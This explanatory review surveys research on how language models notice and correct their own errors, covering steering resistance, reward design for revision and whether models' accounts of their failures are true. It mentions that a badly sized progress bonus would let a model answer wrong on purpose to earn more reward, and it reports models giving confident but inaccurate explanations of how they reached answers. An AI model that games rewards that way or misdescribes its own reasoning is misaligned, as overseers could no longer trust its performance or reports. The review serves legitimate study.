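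Changing an internal signal changed how likely the model was to write "wait", which passes part of the fourth test set out earlier. But a model can have low confidence without having detected an error. In about 87% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, although it proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average. Most of these models' backtracking therefore led back to the same answer, much as Kang's group found.

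Confidence is only one influence on whether a model writes "wait". Without steering, stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether the model stopped at an answer. The researchers derived a second direction from the difference between final and earlier proposals. It controlled "wait" about as well as the first but barely changed the models' stated confidence, so a model can become more likely to backtrack without reporting more doubt.

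When Cheng and colleagues steered models continuously towards confidence from the middle of a trace onwards, the models wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens and four fewer proposals on average, with little loss of accuracy. Many of the rechecks that the steering removed had evidently contributed little to accuracy.

### Pushing a model off topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied unprompted restarts. They gave five models 38 simple requests, such as explaining how to organise a closet, while steering each model towards an unrelated topic, such as cooking. They applied the steering at every token, using features from a sparse autoencoder, so it continued after a model had tried to correct itself.

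The researchers set the strength separately for each feature, aiming for first attempts that averaged 30 points out of 100 for relevance. A lower strength had little effect, and a higher one produced nonsense. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the responses and counted a new attempt only if the response explicitly started again, for example with "wait, that's not right".

In one response, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while steering pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

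Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered responses. The last attempt scored higher than the first in about half of these, which gives the study's main measure:

share of responses that restart and improve = 7.4% × 51% = 3.8%

McKenzie and colleagues call this behaviour *endogenous steering resistance*. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of responses. They also differed from Llama-3.3-70B in design or training, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference.

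The result doesn't seem to depend on the scoring model or on the type of steering. When four other language models scored the responses, Llama-3.3-70B still had by far the most restarts. Steering with directions derived from random Wikipedia articles produced successful restarts in 3.6% of 278 responses.

Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials. At least on these requests, they did not produce "wait, that's not right" at random. But the requests were easy and the unsteered answers averaged 91 points, so the trials don't show how often the models would wrongly reject a good answer to a difficult question.

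### Does the model sense the steering or read the text?

Steering changes both the model's activations and the text it writes, and either could trigger the restart. To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues took the off-topic beginnings of steered responses, which served as planted errors, and had Llama-3.3-70B continue them without steering.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the planted text. With steering active, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of responses to the same requests. This rate is below the overall 7.4% because the researchers chose requests with long off-topic responses, which excluded requests where the model corrected itself early.

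Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even if the model doesn't sense the steering. The steering mainly interfered with the repair. Without steering, about 95% of restarts improved the response, compared with about 50% with steering.

What the model did after restarting is harder to explain, because it often stayed on topic while the steering continued. On-topic text makes further on-topic text more likely, so the researchers tested whether this was the whole explanation. They scored the text from 447 successful restarts and compared it with new steered continuations:

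| Condition | Average relevance score |
|---|---|
| Steered, with no on-topic text to continue | 8.7 |
| Steered, continuing an on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
| Steered, after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

The ordinary passage raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the recovery.

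The unexplained half may be smaller than it looks. The researchers took the corrections from responses that had improved after a restart, but did not select the new continuations for success. Some corrections may have scored well because they came from lucky runs. The wording of a correction may also steer a model back more effectively than an ordinary on-topic passage.

### Removing 26 features

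McKenzie and colleagues also looked for parts of the model that contribute to restarts. They found 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether a request was paired with its own response or with a response to another request. Switching these features off while the model was being steered reduced restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%.

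Ablating random features that were similarly active didn't reduce restarts, so general damage alone doesn't explain the fall. First attempts were also about as good as before. The researchers had used the original 38 requests to find the features, so they then tried 20 new ones. Successful restarts fell from 5.0% to 3.8% of responses, a difference of only three responses out of about 240 in each condition. Restarts of any kind fell further, from 9.6% to 5.9%.

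About half of the 26 features were more active for mismatched responses, as an off-topic detector should be. The rest showed no clear difference or were more active for proper responses. Yet ablating either group alone reduced restarts. It is unclear what these features represent, as with the features for panic and admitted mistakes in answer thrashing. They contribute to explicit restarts, but most restarts still occurred without them.

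### More restarts without better repairs

Instructions had a much larger effect than ablation. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of responses instead of 7.4%. The share of restarts that improved the response stayed at about half.

Training had a similar effect on a smaller model. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses that contained an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and then a proper answer. They mixed these with ordinary responses and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the mixture. For the responses with off-topic passages, they trained the model only on the admission and the proper answer, so that it would not learn to go off topic.

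The model restarted more often under steering when its training mixture contained more corrections, but its success rate after a restart did not rise. This is consistent with the model having learned to use the wording of correction without learning how to correct errors, but the steering may also have limited how good any second attempt could be. The researchers tried only one training method and never trained the model while steering it.

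### How the two main studies fit together

| | Kumaran and colleagues | McKenzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Failure | Wrong answers to trivia questions | Responses that steering pushed off topic |
| What starts the check | The researchers ask for a verdict | The model restarts unprompted |
| False alarms | 2% of right answers | No restarts in 7,892 unsteered responses |
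| Failures noticed | 32% of wrong answers | Restarts in 7.4% of steered responses, not all of which had failed |
| Success after trying again | About a third of changed wrong answers | About half of restarts |

In both studies, the models rarely objected to good attempts but accepted most bad ones. Noticing an error was also only weakly linked to fixing it. Gemma's verdict was a poor predictor of whether its next answer would be right, and Llama's success rate barely changed when instructions made it restart four times as often.

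The studies seem to disagree about whether noticing an error depends on an internal signal. Kumaran and colleagues found a signal that carried more information than the model's stated confidence or token probabilities. McKenzie and colleagues found that the visible text was enough to make the model restart.

These findings are compatible. The model computes the newline signal from the question and the answer, so the signal also depends on reading the text. Llama restarts even when it isn't steered, so its restarts can be explained without supposing that it monitors its own activations for interference. It could still be reading its off-topic text, evaluating it internally and restarting because of the result.

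The failures also require different checks. A passage about body positions is visibly out of place in an answer about probability, while a wrong name in a trivia answer usually looks as plausible as the right one. Gemma had to draw on stored knowledge to reject the name. Neither study showed the newline signal causing an unprompted correction of a factual error.

### Checks that only match digits

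Some internal checks are much shallower than a comparison with stored knowledge. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied how four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, judge solutions to addition problems, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The researchers changed one of the 13s to a wrong number such as 16 and asked each model whether the solution was valid.

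Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdict to a small set of *attention heads*, components that let the model draw on earlier tokens while it processes a later one. Some of these heads responded strongly when the digits of the sum matched those of the final answer. They call these *consistency heads*.

As expected of such a check, all four models had great difficulty with solutions that repeat the same wrong number, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly judged both the faulty solution and its error-free counterpart in about 60% of pairs when only one number was wrong, but in only 12% when the solution repeated the error.

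The researchers then patched six consistency heads with activations from a solution whose numbers disagreed. This was enough to make Qwen reject many of the repeated errors. It rejected them because the patch made the numbers appear to disagree, not because it had worked out that 5 + 8 is 13.

The models failed even though they answered the sums correctly every time. A probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, but the models matched digits in the middle layers, before the sum was ready. Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors improved by around 81% when the researchers copied its activations from layer 22 back into layer 1.

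This suggests one way a model can compute the right answer and still accept a wrong one. The experiment covered only single-digit additions in small models, and larger models may check sums differently. Digit matching also can't explain Gemma's trivia verdicts, because a short answer usually has no second copy in the prompt to match.

### Pushing every draft the same way

A revision can also improve an answer without any check at all. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *An Explanation of Intrinsic Self-Correction via Linear Representations and Latent Concepts*, describe prompted review as a kind of steering. In their account, an instruction to revise shifts the activations along fixed directions that stand for concepts such as "toxic" and "non-toxic":

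h′ = h + λ₁ℓ₁ + λ₂ℓ₂ + … + λₘℓₘ

Here h is the model's activations before the instruction and h′ those after it, each ℓ is the direction of a concept, and each λ is the strength of the push. Suppose that only one concept matters and that r is the starting ratio of toxic to non-toxic probability. If S is the total push over all rounds, measured by how far it separates the scores of toxic and non-toxic tokens, their assumptions give

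probability of a toxic token = re^(−S) ÷ (1 + re^(−S))

With r = 1, the probability starts at 50%. If each round adds 1 to S, the probability falls to 27%, 12% and then 5%. Each round has the same effect on S whether the draft was toxic or harmless, so the text improves without any step in the process identifying a fault.

Lee and colleagues assume that the words of each response don't alter the activations, so the formula leaves out any effect of reading the draft. Without that effect, the model couldn't evaluate the draft. They acknowledge that the assumption generally doesn't hold in practice.

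The experiment gives the account limited support. A model with 7 billion parameters continued 500 sentences and then revised its continuations over four rounds. When the model was instructed to be non-toxic, the average toxicity score fell from 0.14 to 0.07, mostly in the first round. The score rose from 0.13 to 0.40 when the model was instructed to be toxic.

The researchers also measured how far each shift in the activations favoured the 100 most toxic tokens over the 100 least toxic ones. In the first round, the instruction to be toxic produced a large difference, as predicted, and the non-toxic instruction produced almost none. In later rounds, the toxic instruction shifted the activations away from the most toxic tokens, even though the responses stayed toxic. A fixed shift may explain a change of tone in one round, but correcting a fact or a sum requires different changes for different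 drafts.

### A direction that exists before the habit

An internal signal can also be present in a model that never writes "wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares Llama-3.1-8B, a *base model* that has had only pre-training, with a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by further training.

They collected 300 traces from the reasoning model and had GPT-4o mark where the reasoning model backtracked. They ran both models on these traces and computed a direction from the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Using earlier tokens made the direction more likely to capture a cause of the backtracking rather than the word "wait" itself.

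Steering the reasoning model with this direction made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, even when the direction came from the base model's activations. Steering the base model with either model's version of the direction did not make it backtrack. The two versions were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training gave an existing direction a new use.

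When the researchers applied the output layer to the direction, as in the logit lens, it did not favour backtracking words. The direction must therefore affect later computations that lead to "wait", rather than simply raising the word's score.

But the backtracking direction is a poor signal of an error. It was active throughout ordinary reasoning, often with no backtracking afterward, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was not active. The researchers think it is one of several influences on backtracking. Adding random noise to the activations also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often while its text stayed coherent, although the direction had a much stronger effect.

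The study covers one small reasoning model, and what the direction represents in the base model is unknown. It could be doubt, difficulty or something less closely related to errors, which further training then connected to writing "wait".

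## How training produces the habit of self-correction

A model can learn to write "wait, that's wrong" in two ways. One is *imitation*, in which the model learns to predict text that contains corrections, either in pre-training or in *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples). The other is *outcome reward*, a form of *reinforcement learning* in which the model writes many answers, software checks the final results, and training makes the text of the right answers more likely.

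The two methods suggest different things about restarts:

| | Imitation of corrections | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model restarts | More often if the training text contains more corrections | More often if restarts lead to right answers, otherwise less often |
| How often a restart succeeds | Need not change | Should rise |

Imitating corrections could also teach a model to correct mistakes, because it has to work out the right step to accurately predict the text that follows "wait" in a correction.

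### Mistakes followed at once by corrections

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with computer-generated maths problems. Each problem lists quantities that depend on one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in different classrooms, and each sentence of the solution works out one of them. The sums are easy, so a model's usual mistake is to start on a quantity before it has worked out the others it depends on. If there are twice as many apples as pears, for example, the model must count the pears first.

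Ye and colleagues first pre-trained models on correct solutions only. Just after a model named a quantity, a probe predicted whether the model could calculate it yet. The probe was right 99% of the time overall, and it detected a model's first mistake in a solution in about 60% of cases. The researchers suggest that a model starts working out how to calculate a quantity only after naming it, and can then better detect that something is missing. This is much like the gap between recall and recognition in the trivia experiments.

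Detecting the mistakes didn't help much, though. The researchers added a program that went back to the end of the previous sentence whenever the probe reported a mistake, and had the model write the next one again. These are the results on problems with 23 operations, when the training problems had at most 15:

| Training and method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 78% |
| Correct solutions only, with retries when the probe reports a mistake | 80% |
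| Correct solutions only, with retries from a perfect detector | 85% |
| Solutions with inserted mistakes and corrections | 94% |

The second and third rows show results with up to ten retries per solution. Even with perfect error detection, many problems remained unsolved, because each retry was just another sample from a model that had already made a mistake.

For the last row, the researchers pre-trained a new model on solutions containing mistakes. Before each sentence, with a probability of 50%, they inserted a quantity that the model couldn't calculate yet, followed by a special token that meant "go back". After each insertion, they applied the same 50% chance again, so some sentences had several false starts. They trained it on the same number of tokens as the original model, and therefore on fewer problems.

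Such a model usually made far fewer mistakes than its training text contained. If r is the probability of an insertion, the training text has an average of r/(1 − r) mistakes before each sentence. At r = 0.2, that is about five in a solution of 20 sentences. Models trained at that rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, because a correct step still had 80% of the probability at each point and the researchers had the software favour likely tokens.

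The longer version of the paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), includes a test with fake mistakes. The researchers inserted a later step from the same correct solution and marked it as a false start, although the model could sometimes have calculated that step already. At an insertion rate of 20%, average accuracy across all the test sets rose from 91.8% to 95.1%, almost as much as with real mistakes (96.2%). At 50%, it fell to 74.6% with fake mistakes but reached 97.5% with real ones. Perhaps the model had learned to withdraw correct steps.

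Fine-tuning worked less well. The researchers took the model that had seen only correct solutions and trained it on corrections with LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With real mistakes at 20%, average accuracy ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the settings, so the best result was barely above the original 91.8%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised average accuracy to 96.9%, but took as many tokens as the original pre-training.

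Ye and colleagues conclude that developers should put corrections into pre-training and strongly advise against teaching them by fine-tuning. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that LoRA fine-tuning wasn't enough for these models and problems. The corrections were also simpler than most. The mistake always came immediately before the "go back" token, so the model never had to locate an earlier fault or explain one.

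### The "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that seemed to learn self-correction from outcome reward alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from a base model, with no fine-tuning on worked examples, and rewarded it for right answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training software scored each answer against the others:

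Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. "Wait" becomes more likely if it appears mostly in right answers, whether or not it helped to produce them.

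During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a high-school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and at one point its use of "wait" suddenly increased. An intermediate version interrupted a solution with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presented this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops such strategies by itself.

A few weeks later, Liu, Chen and colleagues reported in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025) that several base models wrote phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again" before any reinforcement learning, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. In March, for *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the same group ran the base model that DeepSeek had trained into R1-Zero. It too produced lines like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero's training had therefore made an existing habit more common.

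Liu and colleagues also found that base models' reflections often failed to improve their answers. Some replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and others just repeated themselves. In one small model, most of the reflection phrases appeared in wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model solved only about a third of similar problems when prompted in the same format, so most of the phrases would have appeared in wrong answers even if they had no connection with accuracy.

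Liu and colleagues made a better comparison in the follow-up. They sampled 100 of R1-Zero's answers to each question and separated those with reflection from those without. On nearly half the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, since the comparison is between answers to the same question, but R1-Zero may have reflected more when an attempt was already going badly.

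They also question whether R1-Zero's longer answers were a sign of better reflection. The training method may divide each answer's score by its length. In the example above, a wrong answer of 200 tokens would then get a penalty of 0.0029 per token, and one of 2,000 tokens would get 0.00029. This favours long wrong answers over short ones, and a model can lengthen an answer by repeatedly checking it.

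### Where the word comes from

The broadest evidence on the origin of "wait" comes from Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, who counted the word in the output of 120 models and intermediate versions of models. They counted a model as using it if it wrote "wait" at least 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens:

| Training | Models that use "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
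|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model that doesn't use it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model that doesn't use it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already uses it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

In the first group, accuracy on a standard set of maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, so the models improved without the word. Other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it.

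Kou and colleagues could narrow down when OLMo-3 began to write "wait" often, because its developers released versions of the model from every stage of training. The model wrote the word 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main part of pre-training and 4.03 times after the next stage, for which the developers had added reasoning traces to the text. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13.

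Kou and colleagues found that some Qwen2.5 base models don't use "wait", while Liu and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 family reflected the most. These findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues left the ambiguous "wait" out of their count and searched 40,000 responses per model, enough to find rare phrases.

Neither study shows that a model without the word can't correct itself. *Understanding Aha Moments* mentions an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero's training in which the model developed complex self-correction but never adopted the "wait, wait" tone. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the released R1 model, but not R1-Zero, on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, so R1 could have picked up much of its style by imitation.

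### What reward does to an existing habit

Outcome reward can also remove the word "Wait" from a model's output. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait", and the model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model didn't use the word in about three million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

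The fine-tuned model may have stopped writing "Wait" because nearly half of its answers hit the training's length limit and received no reward. But the word also disappeared from finished answers, and it almost entirely disappeared again when the researchers raised the limit. In traces that were correct to begin with, "Wait" probably marked few real errors, so the model lost little by dropping it.

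This fits the prediction that outcome reward keeps restarts only if they help, but training details also matter. The OLMo-3 base model already used "wait". The word became slightly less common when Kou and colleagues trained that model with their own method, whereas the developers' method had made it more common.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that a habit of retrying was important for reinforcement learning to work. They trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more than Llama. Before training, Qwen already showed four habits that Llama lacked: checking its results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Llama improved much more with reinforcement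 learning after a little fine-tuning on examples of these habits, of which backtracking and checking mattered most.

These results seem to conflict with the 17 runs in which accuracy rose without "wait". The tasks may explain the difference. In Countdown, the first combination is usually wrong, so playing consists mostly of trying again, while a model can solve many maths problems in one pass. Gandhi and colleagues also studied what the models did rather than which words they used.

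If these habits are useful, developers may want to teach them before reinforcement learning begins. *SkillFactory* (2025) describes one way to do this by training a model on examples made from its own output. The resulting models checked their work and retried more often than the original ones, particularly on unfamiliar tasks. Models that imitate examples of retrying would be expected to retry more, and the increase doesn't show that each retry is more likely to succeed.

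### Why a model may learn never to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) measured the attempts before and after a revision separately. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash to review its solution to a maths problem by telling it there might be an error.

They first tried several kinds of imitation. The last two columns show the share of all problems on which the answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong:

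| Training examples | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

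A model trained only on successful revisions kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which both the first and the revised answer were right mostly stopped this, but the model also fixed fewer wrong answers. The added examples made the model less likely to revise but did little to improve its ability to fix errors.

The wrong answers in the training examples came from the original model, which was part of the problem. As training went on, the model got better at correcting those stored answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

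Rewarding both answers for being right has a different weakness. If each right answer earns 1 point, a model that always repeats its first answer gets the same points twice. Revising earns more only if it fixes more answers than it spoils. Before training, Gemini fixed 4.6 answers per 100 problems and spoiled 15.8, so it could earn more by improving its first answer and then leaving it alone. Once the model stops revising, there are no good revisions to reward. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse".

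Their method, SCoRe, has two stages:

1. The model earns reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can't do well by improving the first answer, so it has to learn to revise.
2. The model earns reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress from the first to the second.

To see what the bonus does, let r₁ and r₂ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A simple bonus for progress would be α(r₂ − r₁), where α sets its size. With α = 0.5, the rewards would be:

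| First answer → second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| right → right | 2 | 2 |
| wrong → right | 1 | 1.5 |
| right → wrong | 1 | 0.5 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, correcting a wrong answer earns the same total reward as replacing a right answer with a wrong one. The bonus makes the correction earn more, but it can't be too large. If α is above 1, a mistake followed by a correction earns more than two right answers, so the model could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose, unless the bonus affects only the training of the second answer.

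On maths problems, revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. After SCoRe training, revision raised accuracy by about 4.4 points. Most of that 15.6-point improvement came from undoing the harm revision had done. On coding problems, SCoRe improved the effect of revision by 9.1 points compared with the original model.

### More restarts or better ones

Kumar and colleagues' results for imitation training fit the prediction that examples change how often a model revises more than how well. So do the steering experiments, in which the fine-tuned Llama restarted more often but did not succeed more often. But imitation sometimes teaches a model more than the wording of a correction. The models that Ye and colleagues pre-trained on corrections became much more accurate and rarely went back to revise, and Tsui's fine-tuning on reasoning traces removed most of a model's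 blind spot for its own errors.

For outcome reward, the best test is one that Kou and colleagues ran on OLMo-3. They gave the model partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences:

| | After an error | After correct steps | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

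After training, the model was better at telling errors from correct steps, as expected from outcome reward, but it also said "wait" more often after correct steps. If 5% of the steps in a solution were wrong, only about 13% of the model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, compared with 11% before training.

The test measures whether the model notices an error, not whether it then fixes it. In a separate check, human experts labelled 60 sentences from the model, and their labels suggested that the share containing a real revision had risen from 1.3% to 15.9%. Two language models were given the same sentences, and the labels from one of them showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%. The sample is small, but this disagreement is another reason to be careful with automatic counts of self-correction.

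Outcome reward does little to discourage false alarms. If a model writes "wait", checks a correct step and still reaches the right answer, it earns the full reward as long as it stays within the length limit. This could help explain why so many of the reflections that Kang and colleagues counted ended with the answer they started with.

The model does lose reward for some false alarms. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, noticed what it calls an "Oops Moment" while training a Qwen model with outcome reward. The model reached the right result, reflected on it needlessly and changed it to a wrong one. The reward penalizes such an answer but gives little indication of where it went wrong, because the lower score applies to the correct reasoning as well as to the "wait" that overturned it.

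## Whether the model's account of why it failed is true

Outcome reward depends on the final answer, so a model earns nothing extra for giving the true reason for a mistake. If it says it miscounted the syllables in its haiku because it ran "through it" together, readers can recount the syllables but can't see whether it did that while counting. It may have picked a reason people often give for miscounting.

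### A causal test for self-reports

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a minimal test for such claims. A model's report about itself counts as introspective, whether or not the model is conscious, if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report.

A model's report about itself can be accurate even if the model didn't arrive at it by examining itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, but only because its training taught it to.

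In the first of two examples, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The model listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times". It can't read aloud, and this version didn't write a reasoning trace in which it could have revised a draft. Some of the other steps loosely correspond to how a model works. For instance, the rhymes in the opening lines influence the later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most likely imitating the way people talk about writing, so they don't count its report as introspection.

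A more modest claim about the poem, such as "I chose the rhyme first", might have been accurate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined the features active inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing them there changed the final word. The paper reports planned words of this kind in about half of the poems it examined. The claim would still fail the causal test if the model made it only because poets often do.

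The second example concerns *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = e^(score(t)/T) ÷ (sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens)

If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one gets 88% of the probability at a temperature of 0.5 and 66% at 1.5. A model doesn't receive the temperature as an input, and it can't have learned the value in training because the user chooses it for each conversation.

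When Comșa and Shanahan directly asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it didn't have one, and sometimes it confused the term with body temperature. They got better results by having it write a sentence about elephants and then judge the setting from that sentence. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH".

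Comșa and Shanahan accept this as introspection because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, and the style led the model to its answer. They chose the examples to illustrate a concept and didn't measure how often the model was right, though they note that it sometimes got the temperature wrong.

Anyone else could have made the same inference from the same sentence. Lindsey mentions this objection, from Siyuan Song and colleagues, and largely agrees with it. He adds two conditions. The state must influence the report inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as a state of its own, something like "I have a thought about love", rather than merely tending to write "love".

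The weaker test is enough for a claim like "this line is wrong", since a model can find the fault by rereading. The stricter conditions matter when the reason for the fault isn't in the text, because then the model can only guess at it from rereading.

### Adding one way and describing another

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92, the other worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. But Anthropic reports that when the model was asked how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

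The model's account explained well why the answer is 95, but it didn't accurately describe how the model got it. The model's training text contains many explanations of carrying but probably none of the two paths, which the model developed on its own during training.

An explanation of a mistake could be false in the same way. Suppose the rough estimate had been ten too low and the model had answered 85. A person who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so "I forgot to carry the 1" would sound like the right explanation, but it would be false because the model's method didn't involve carrying.

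This is one case from one small model, and the evidence for the two paths is indirect. The researchers traced them in a simplified copy of the model and tested the copy's predictions on the original. They estimate the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The result also concerns sums a model does without written working. If the model had written out each column and carried the 1 on the page, a reader could check the description against the text.

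### A word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey's prefill experiment tested a simpler claim about the past, whether the model had meant to write a word. To *prefill* a reply is to write part of it on the model's behalf. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", with an instruction to name the word it thought of.
2. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer.
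3. The next message asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Claude models typically called the word "bread" an accident, which was correct. They could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and finding "bread" an unlikely answer, or they could have used their earlier activations, which contain a prediction of the answer.

To separate these explanations, Lindsey added the concept of "bread" to the activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the word appeared. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply disowned the word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned it significantly less often when he added the matching concept at a layer slightly over halfway through the model. Adding an unrelated concept, or adding the matching concept after the word, didn't have the same effect. The change was largest in Opus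 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of the other Claude models.

The sentence was the same in every condition, so the earlier activations must have affected the verdict. This is better evidence of a causal link than either of Comșa and Shanahan's examples. But the added concept might have made "bread" seem relevant to the sentence, rather than making the model look as if it had planned to say it. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between these two. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the concept hadn't overwritten it.

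The model's claim that it had meant to say "bread" depended on its internal state, but the reason it gave for thinking of the word was invented, because Lindsey had put the concept there. In one example, the reason was so strange that the model took it back, but in another it was plausible, and the model stated it with confidence.

Lindsey's success rate of about 20% comes from a separate test, in which he told the model that he might add a "thought" to its activations and asked whether it detected one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept at that rate when he used the best layer and strength, and it never reported a thought in 100 trials without an added concept. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. People who ask a model why it failed usually give it no such explanation either.

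Some failures in this test look like ordinary self-correction. In one reply, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, then began to describe its normal state as "my typical amphitheaters", wrote "wait, that's odd" and reported a thought about amphitheaters. It could have noticed the word by reading its own output, so Lindsey didn't count such replies as successes.

### What later studies add

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model can pass the injected-thoughts test by detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials, even when explicitly told to distinguish an injection from the effect of the prompt.

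Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because people outside Anthropic have no access to those models' activations. Their criticism also applies less directly to the prefill experiment, because an unrelated concept should have seemed at least as unusual there as the matching one. But it is relevant to explanations of failure, since a model may correctly report that something went wrong inside it and still misidentify the problem.

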